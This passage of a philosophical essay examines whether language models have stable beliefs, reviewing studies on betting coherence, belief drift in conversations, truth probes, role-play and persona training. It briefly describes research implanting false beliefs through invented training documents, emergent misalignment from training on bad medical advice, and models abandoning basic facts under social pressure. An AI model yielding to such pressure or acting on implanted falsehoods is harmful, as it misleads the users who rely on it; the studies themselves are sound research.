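| Setting | What is unknown | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Whether a patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf, a party game with secret roles | Whether a certain player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
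| Social science experiments | Whether the average outcome is higher in condition A than in condition B | Which condition a follow-up should prioritise |

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, one as a number, one as a range and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One asked only what to do, four gave a probability above which the model should act, four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

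The hypothesis is that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. Stated probabilities scatter randomly around *z*. For decisions, we can write Smolin and Wilder's formula in terms of odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*):

odds of "yes" = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)^β

Here *t* is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β, which must be positive, measures how sharply its answers change around that threshold. Both depend on the prompt but not on the case. If *t* is one third and β is 3, a model with *z* = 0.6 has odds of (1.5 ÷ 0.5)³ = 27 of saying yes, so it says yes about 96% of the time. With *z* = 0.2, it says yes about 11% of the time. The formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number.

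Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order; guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the strongest models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Scores were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with capability, from Gemma 3 4B at the bottom to GPT-5.6 Terra near the top.

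For the most capable models, predictions also stayed accurate for decisions in a form or setting not used in the fitting. Asking these models just once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

This is good evidence that one degree of belief can explain a strong model's answers to separate prompts. Every prompt told the model to reason first, so it may have estimated a probability each time and then applied the rule it was given. An interpretationist would not object to that. But each case was a single decision with the evidence supplied, so the results are weaker evidence about facts recalled from training, such as Twain's birthplace, or about long conversations.

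### Saying 60% and refusing a 2:1 bet

Smolin and Wilder ask what to conclude if a model outputs a 60% probability for an event but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. At 60%, its expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, and it breaks even at a probability of one third. Taken at face value, the refusal suggests the model assigns the event a probability below one third.

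We can't tell from a single refusal whether the model has a coherent degree of belief. We need to see how it bets in many cases. If it accepts bets whenever it would report more than 70% and refuses otherwise, one number predicts both its reports and its bets, and it refused at 60% because its threshold is too cautious. If it accepts as often at 20% as at 90%, no single degree of belief explains both its reports and its bets.

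The weaker models were closer to the first pattern, though their answers were noisy. Their decisions generally followed the hidden number, but their thresholds differed between prompts that should have been equivalent. They were also often more reluctant to act when the decision was a bet, though Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might justify this caution. These differences were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, which also came closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

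A refusal is not an assertion, so the model doesn't contradict itself by reporting a 60% probability and also refusing. It would if it explained its refusal by saying that the event was less than one-third likely.

### Branching a conversation

Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs belong to a model or to one of its instances. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without giving a probability. They sampled five passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases per setting, then continued each passage five times to get separate probability estimates.

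About half of the variation among a case's 25 estimates came from differences between the passages they followed. The estimates could still have been close together, since half of a small variation is small. In a second experiment, answers from one branch helped to predict answers from another, but answers from the same branch were usually better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin.

The weights and the evidence therefore seem to determine part of a model's degree of belief, and the reasoning in each conversation determines the rest. This supports treating each conversation as having its own speaker, at least on questions the model has to work out.

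### Beliefs that do not hold still

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might contain a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. The first reply cannot explain instability within a conversation. The second works only where the changing answers follow what users seem to want.

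Neither reply explains the betting results that Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events, then showed them a prediction market's prices and asked them to bet. No model bet in line with its own stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time. Seeing the price might have changed a model's estimate, but a model that moves part of the way from 70% towards a price of 50% should still bet that the event will happen.

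Each model tended to choose the same sides under two different payoff rules, so the bets were not random. An interpretationist could say that the bets, rather than the stated probabilities, reveal what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder's results may differ partly because they used newer models and partly because they instructed the models to reason before every answer. Pal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy and calibration were poor predictors of how well its bets matched its stated beliefs.

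Views can also shift over a long conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a task, and asked again. In the debate and persuasion tasks, two models argued over moral dilemmas and over whether to comply with certain requests. In the other tasks, a model read or researched political material. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed.

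| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

GPT-5's answers to the political questions changed in only 1.7% of cases after research, which suggests that they varied little by chance. The rates for debate and persuasion would probably be lower on settled questions, because Geng and colleagues chose topics on which models from different companies often disagree. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a view. GPT-5's choices changed in 43.3% of cases after persuasion, so its actions only partly followed the change in its stated views.

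In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would keep commitments on which much else depends, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They applied social pressure and general sceptical arguments but gave no evidence against the claims themselves. They counted a model as giving way if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement in even one of five runs. All eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, gave way in some conversations. So did eight successors from February 2026, although some, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted for longer. Sokol and colleagues do not report how often the models gave way, and they did not test people.

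It is also unclear whether the models that gave way had changed their beliefs. GPT-4o then described ships fading into the haze above a vast plain, but someone telling a story could do the same. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model could be pretending without saying so. An interpretationist would look at the model's other behaviour in the same conversation. If it still planned a flight from Tokyo to Los Angeles across the Pacific, we could predict its actions better by assuming it believed the Earth is round than by assuming it believed what it had just professed.

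A model that gives the same answer every time may still change it when the context changes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Measured by semantic entropy, the model had no uncertainty about them. When the researchers added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the conversation agreed on him. Deferring to several others about an obscure fact may be reasonable. Xu and colleagues also tested true but irrelevant statements about the wrong person, and being misled by those is harder to defend.

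In their main tests, on four models, most of the drops were much smaller. They could partly predict which answers would hold up by asking related questions, such as questions about Viana's career. If *p*₀ is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same figures for *m* related questions, their score is

*p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*).

If a model always answers the original question correctly, but answers two related ones correctly 90% and 40% of the time, its score is √0.36 = 0.6. When other speakers applied the pressure, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8% on the 35% with the lowest. An interpretationist should expect this difference, since a belief about Viana ought to help predict answers to more than one question.

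Stronger models were not more stable on every measure. The gap between high-scoring and low-scoring questions showed no clear trend with size across Qwen2.5 models. Under debate and persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated views more than twice as often as GPT-OSS-120B. The open models shifted little after reading, which Geng and colleagues attribute to a limited ability to learn from long contexts. A model that follows an argument better may also be easier to persuade.

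### Choosing an object without choosing one

A model's answers can be consistent with each other even when it has no settled belief about their subject. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a version of Twenty Questions. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had chosen. The main game continued without that question or its answer.

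GPT-4o, Seed-1.6, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each changed the item they named at least once in 94% to 100% of games, depending on the model and the version of the game. In one illustration, the named item changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, although every answer so far is true of both. GPT-4o changed its item in every game, yet the researchers found no contradictions among its answers to the questions.

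If we took the model to believe that its object was the Arctic bear, we could predict its answers for a while, but not what it would say when asked to name the object. This is probably because the visible conversation contained no record of a choice. Each answer only had to be consistent with the earlier ones, and several objects fit those answers. The models could keep to one object when the context named it.

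### One map or several

People's beliefs are not perfectly unified either. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east–west, that the railway ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines Lewis pointing one way for north when he is on the street and at right angles to that when he is on the train. Lewis never acts as if the town had an impossible layout, so Egan thinks that attributing one inconsistent set of beliefs to him explains little. It is better to think of his beliefs as an atlas with two consistent maps, one that guides him on the street and another that guides him on the train.

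Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, develop this into a theory of how people store beliefs. Each fragment is a separate store, and several fragments can hold copies of the same belief. Two contradictory beliefs trigger a revision if they are in the same fragment, but need not if they are in different ones. New information normally updates one fragment at a time, so an old belief can remain in another fragment and return when irrelevant surroundings change.

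Some of the evidence about models fits this picture well. Egan's Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but immediately says yes when asked whether it was Gretl. Models that struggle to recall a fact in reverse can likewise recognise it among several options. Egan also discusses a shrewd chess player who gives sincere but terrible advice. Similarly, the bets made by Pal and colleagues' models followed one pattern and their stated probabilities followed another. The models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained seemed to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries.

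Fragments cannot explain, however, why random sampling gives both "yes" and "no" in exactly the same context, since no change of circumstances brings a different fragment into use. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version of their analysis with two hidden numbers per case, and it predicted no better than the version with one. They therefore found no sign that bets and probability reports drew on separate beliefs.

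The theory also risks becoming trivial. Egan warns that if we can posit a new fragment for every small change in circumstances, we can "explain" any behaviour. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, neither describes the mind more accurately nor explains more. Egan's worry is especially serious for language models, because almost every prompt differs from every other. We should posit a fragment only if it predicts new answers. If a model's French answers about a city helped us predict its other French answers but not its English ones, a French fragment would be a reasonable hypothesis. A fragment that covered only one wording of one question would merely restate what the model had said.

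When two fragments produce conflicting outputs, the contents of those outputs still contradict each other. Fragmentation explains how one believer can assert both without noticing. If the division is deep enough, however, we should count two believers, and Egan leaves open how deep it must be.

### Changing one's mind

Someone who changes their mind replaces one view with another, whereas a fragmented believer keeps both. One way to tell these cases apart is to restore the original circumstances. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a dog that learns in one location to expect food when a bell rings, then unlearns this in another. When it returns to the first location, it salivates at the bell again, so the original association had survived.

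By this test, models hardly ever change their minds for good. If a user persuades a model to correct a total, the old total may well return in a new conversation. The philosopher Grace Helton's account of belief might seem to turn this into an argument that models have no beliefs:

1. A thinker has a belief only if it ought to revise that belief in the face of strong contrary evidence.
2. It ought to do so only if it can.
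3. A trained model cannot, because its weights no longer change.
4. So a trained model has no beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the third premise. Models learn from examples and corrections in their context and can revise a view for as long as the conversation lasts. People also forget some of what they learn. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, a model's active beliefs can respond to evidence even if the dispositions stored in its weights do not.

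If a model has really changed its view during a conversation, the new view should guide its later answers and actions, not just its reply to the person who objected. The model may have changed its view for a bad reason, as people sometimes do. But a model that revises its views sensibly should give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. Pal and colleagues tested this by telling models that their answers were wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model always held on more firmly to answers in which it was more confident, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

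The models handled new evidence less well. Pal and colleagues gave them part of a patient's record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. For every model except GPT-4o, the revised probability predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the original one.

The conflicting answers to Mia's parents are not a change of mind, even if one parent asked an hour after the other. The second conversation did not start from the first answer, so neither answer replaced the other.

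A single degree of belief could still predict both answers. If the model's confidence that 120 mg will not harm Mia is exactly at its threshold for calling a dose safe, Smolin and Wilder's formula gives even odds of "yes" and "no", so half of all pairs of parents would receive conflicting answers. The model would then have one coherent quasi-belief, that the dose is about as likely to be harmless as its threshold requires. The answers would conflict only because the model reported that borderline confidence as an unqualified "yes" to one parent and "no" to the other.

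## Belief as a state inside the network

A program could store a separate ready-made reply to every possible question about France. It would answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital and correct anyone who writes "Lyon", so an interpretationist could predict its behaviour by attributing one belief to it. A representationalist would deny that it has that belief, because nothing inside the program stands for the fact that Paris is the capital. On this view, two outputs express one belief only if the same internal representation, with the same content and role, produces both. The two outputs in the capital pair could express one belief by the interpretationist's test but not by this one.

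We can't tell from the outputs alone which kind of system we have, but with an openly available model, researchers can record the numbers at every layer, change them and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think it is better to look for a model's beliefs inside the network. Bets reveal what people believe because people want the money, but a model can't collect its winnings. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that hypothetical bets are more informative than this objection implies, but the results don't show what produces the model's answers.

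Some sceptics say that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and we keep track of many truths because doing so helped them reproduce. Keeping track of what is true may also help a model predict text.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

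Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. *Accuracy.* It is mostly right about settled questions that the model ought to know. If it were mostly wrong, it couldn't help to explain why the model performs well.
2. *Coherence.* It treats a claim and its negation as opposites, extends to combinations such as "*A* and *B*", and gives the same verdict on sentences with the same content.
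3. *Uniformity.* We can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
4. *Use.* The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

The coherence condition depends on when two sentences count as having the same content. Everyone would expect a model to represent "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false. But suppose a model represents "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" as true and "Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri" as false. A Millian would count this against the representation's coherence because the two names refer to the same person, but a Fregean need not, because the names can differ in sense.

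To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and see whether the outputs change to match. Suppose we push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and then ask what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation. The test is harder when we don't know the model's goal, since both an honest answer and an effective lie may depend on accurate beliefs.

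Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense. But it would have no single representation of truth that we could find once and use for every subject. As weak evidence of this problem, they cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that affirmative and negative sentences about cities could have different truth directions.

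### How to train a truth probe

A truth direction comes from a probe, a small program that tries to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. Researchers collect statements whose truth is known, run each through the model, and record the list of numbers *h* at one layer and one token. They then fit a formula such as

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

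The numbers in *w* set how much each part of the activity counts towards "true", and *b* shifts the total towards "true" or "false". The model doesn't change. If the probe also correctly sorts statements it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information that distinguishes the true statements from the false ones.

The information a probe finds inside the network may not be about truth. The true statements used to train a probe are usually also easy to verify online and accepted by most scientists, and the probe could pick up either property instead. Levinstein and Herrmann tested a published probing method on sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negated sentences.

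Another method, which needs no labels, looks for a direction in the network's activations along which a claim and its denial get opposite scores. But "what most Westerners believe" is about as consistent as "what is true", so consistency alone can't pick out truth. Even a probe that does track truth shows only that the information is present. We need an intervention to find out whether the model uses it.

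### Answers that switch sides during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied what happens to a truth direction as a conversation goes on in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each answer in turn as the model's own reply, and measured the model's internal activity at the word "Yes" or "No". They could then compare the activity for the right and wrong answers, regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

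If φ is the probe's score, *a*⁺ the factual answer to question *q* and *a*⁻ the other answer, their margin score is

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)].

A question whose right answer scores 2 and whose wrong answer scores −3 adds 5 to the margin. If the answers swap scores, it subtracts 5. A negative total means that overall the probe places the wrong answers on the "true" side.

In a preliminary test, a user told the model that it was opposite day, and the conversation included two wrong answers from the model. The margin for ordinary science questions turned negative, and a probe for ethical and unethical answers flipped too. The model's belief about whether sound travels in space presumably had not changed. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the first probe may have tracked the answer the model should give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained new probes on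 ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that the probes had to find a signal that tracked the facts even when the instructions reversed the answers.

These probes also flipped, but only on some subjects. In one conversation, a chatbot discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it began by describing the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some religious traditions) and ended by calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly before and after each conversation.

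| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% | 

The margins followed the same pattern, staying positive for general facts and turning negative for the topic of the conversation. The chakras result is clearer than the other one, for which Lampinen and colleagues had to treat "No" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (felt qualities of experience). Not everyone would agree with that answer.

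Gemma hadn't taken part in either conversation; the researchers replayed existing text as though it had written the chatbot's lines. A live conversation about consciousness had a similar effect. When they gave the model text in which it argued both sides of the question, its activity switched with the side. When they added an exchange in which it criticised its own claims about chakras, the margin partly recovered. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change of belief, and the rapid switching supports that interpretation.

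Stories had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions about that subject barely moved. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it somewhat more, but still less than the conversations. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) reports a different test, in which models judged true statements after being shown unreal claims. Claims from known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, generally led models to withdraw fewer correct judgements than claims about newly invented places did.

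A flip could mean that the model now represents the claim about chakras as true, or that the same direction has come to mean something else in that context. Herrmann and Levinstein would count the second as a failure of uniformity. An intervention gave some support to the second interpretation. After the chakras conversation, pushing the activity before an answer in a direction that normally favoured "Yes" favoured "No" instead. But the intervention used a different direction, at a different token, from the one behind the margin scores. The researchers read those scores after the answer, so they couldn't easily test whether the model used what the probe had found.

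### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) begins with nearly the same example as the Aristotle pair. Its main experiments used 15 personas, not including Aristotle. Ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

For each persona, the study compared two sets of 120 false statements on similar topics, one that the persona would have believed and one that it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Since all the statements are false, a probe that tracks truth should score both sets alike unless the persona has changed what the model represents as true.

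They put each statement in a user message and read the activity at its last token. They then rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. A shift of +0.05 is therefore a twentieth of the distance from the average score for false statements to the average for true ones.

Simply telling Llama 3.3 70B to be Darwin changed its answers but left the representation of truth largely intact. Scores fell for every kind of statement, though they fell less for falsehoods the persona would believe. The researchers also tried three kinds of further training:

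- *Persona fine-tuning* trains the model on 300 questions with answers in the persona's voice.
- *Character training* starts from a short description of the persona's voice and worldview. Another model writes answers that fit it, and the model learns to prefer these to its own out-of-character answers. It then trains on descriptions of itself as the character.
- *Emergent misalignment* is a side effect of training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice. The model begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. For Llama, this happened in 6% of its answers to open-ended questions.

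| Training | Shift towards "true" | Falsehoods defended under challenge | Later answers consistent with the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For the last two columns, the researchers made the model assert a falsehood, then either told it that many experts disagreed or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. After persona fine-tuning, the model usually abandoned the claim, often while still speaking as the persona, which looks more like performance than belief.

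The three shifts measure different things. The +0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, not for beliefs from a persona's era. The +0.12 is the difference between the shifts for the two sets of falsehoods at layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked on chats, the corresponding difference was +0.20 for character training and −0.03 for persona fine-tuning. So we have good reason to think character training goes deeper than persona fine-tuning, but we can't tell from the table how much deeper emergent misalignment goes.

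Training can also rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model. The +0.20 for character training shrank to +0.04 with the original probe. It was +0.39 when they kept the original direction but reset the scale, so much of the drop seems to come from the scale. The effect was positive in all three cases, but its size depended heavily on these choices.

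### Why the two studies differ

In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a few turns of conversation were enough to reverse the scores. In Sturgeon and colleagues', even training on hundreds of answers in character barely moved them. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
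| Source of the role | A conversation in which the model seems to have taken a position | A description of a persona, facts about its life, or further training |
| Claims tested | Claims about the topic of the conversation | A wide range of beliefs from the persona's era |
| Point of measurement | "Yes" or "No" in the model's own answer | The end of a statement in the user's message |

Size alone is unlikely to be the reason. The larger Gemma models changed more than the smallest one, so we would expect a 70B model to change at least as much, although the two families may differ in other ways.

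The choice of claims probably matters more. A conversation about chakras gives the model a position on chakras, but Gemma's representation of general facts did not change. A prompt that describes Darwin contains no argument for the aether, so most of Sturgeon and colleagues' statements may be closer to Gemma's general facts than to its claims about chakras.

The result could also depend on where in the text the model's internal state is measured. At the word "Yes" in its own answer, a model may represent whether the answer fits what it has been saying, which it can't do at the end of a user's statement because it hasn't answered yet. Sturgeon and colleagues say that scoring statements in the model's own turn made no significant difference, but they give no figures for this comparison, and scoring a full statement is different from scoring a one-word answer.

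Making the pretence open may also help keep the model's beliefs about facts from changing. Telling a model to be Darwin marks what follows as a performance, much as asking for a story does. This can't be the whole explanation, because giving the model facts about Darwin's life without his name also had only a small effect. But those facts often failed to make the model adopt the persona at all.

An experiment could separate these explanations by testing one model on one set of claims, varying the kind of role, and reading the activity at both points. Until someone runs it, the studies are compatible. A brief request to play Aristotle probably leaves the model representing the Earth as moving, so the model doesn't believe its own output "The Earth does not move". A long conversation in which it defends Aristotle's astronomy might reverse the activity behind its answers on that subject. The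 weights would still be unchanged, and a new conversation would start without the reversal. In Chalmers's terms, the reversal would change at most an active judgment, not a standing belief.

### Implanted beliefs

Researchers can also try to change a standing belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that treated a false claim as fact, then tested how deeply the models believed it. Sturgeon and colleagues report that the study found implanted beliefs could behave much like genuine knowledge, but that beliefs contradicting basic facts about the world remained brittle. This fits the coherence condition, because a model can accept a false detail about an obscure subject without much conflict, whereas a false claim about gravity would conflict with much of what it already represents.

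*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a variation on this method in which researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though it is false. One such claim was that lipoic acid does not help a particular enzyme to work. The trained model acted on the false claim more often when its instructions told it that it was Qwen than when they told it that it was Claude. The effect was much smaller for most claims that could harm a user, and it disappeared when the documents were in the context instead of the training data. The instructions may have worked partly as a request to play Qwen, since an explicit request to do so had the largest effect.

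Suppose this model says lipoic acid doesn't help the enzyme when it answers as Qwen, and says it does when it answers as Claude. These outputs conflict, but both could come from a single stored belief that lipoic acid helps the enzyme and that Qwen thinks it doesn't. Conflicting outputs therefore don't require conflicting representations. The experiment tested only what the model said, so we don't know whether its internal activity matches this explanation.

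### How well a belief holds up among others

Two equally strong beliefs can differ in how easily they change. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is more likely to change if Sweden is mentioned.

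Their measure uses a probe with three verdicts: true, false and neither. The model *believes* a statement if the verdict is "true", and *does not disbelieve* it if the verdict is "true" or "neither". The stability of a belief *P* is

γ(*P*) = the share of other statements *x* that the model does not disbelieve for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*.

Here Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*, estimated by running the probe on "Given *x*, *P*." The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes. If Pr(*P* | *x*) stays above *t* for 176 of 200 other statements, the stability of *P* is 0.88.

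That was the typical average across 12 models for beliefs about city locations. The average was 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Confidence in a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or fragile in different models, although this could partly be because the models were tested with the same statements and probing method.

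To see whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar strength and challenged each one three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical differences were only one to three percentage points, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations. The measure counted movement in either direction, so it would include a model becoming more confident under pressure.

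The choice of *x* is also a problem, because many of the statements are about unrelated or invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. Learning where Norminsk is shouldn't affect anyone's confidence that Surat is in India. If it changes the probe's output, the belief may be fragile, or the probe may handle odd sentences badly. A stable belief also need not be a good one, since a false belief that persisted despite all contrary evidence would score highly.

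### One belief about bananas, or two

The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Anthropic found Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true, and that the two are not connected. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another. He thinks it is a mistake to ask what the book really thinks.

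Two mechanisms don't necessarily mean two beliefs about bananas, since one belief is about the fruit and the other is about a sentence. A person who speaks no English can have the first without the second, so we should expect a mind to handle them somewhat differently. If the difference in mechanism only reflects this difference in content, it isn't evidence of a divided mind.

The case is harder when both mechanisms carry the same content, that bananas are yellow. An interpretationist would attribute one belief as long as their outputs agreed. Under the strict representationalist definition, there would be two, because different representations produce the outputs. That seems too strict if both mechanisms draw on a common store, just as a person can reach one memory by different routes. We could test whether they do by changing one mechanism. If the model then described bananas as blue and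 also rejected "Bananas are yellow", we would have reason to speak of one belief. If it described them as blue but still called the sentence true, the model would have two separate entries that had matched until then.

Batson's comparison with a book seems to go too far for subjects on which a model's answers are consistent. Smolin and Wilder could use a strong model's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, whereas a reader could predict little about a book's page on pasta from its page on pizza. But Batson's banana example is a reason for caution about truth probes. Researchers train many of these probes on statements labelled "true" or "false", so the probes may read the mechanism that judges sentences and miss the one that supplies the colour when a user asks for a picture of a banana.
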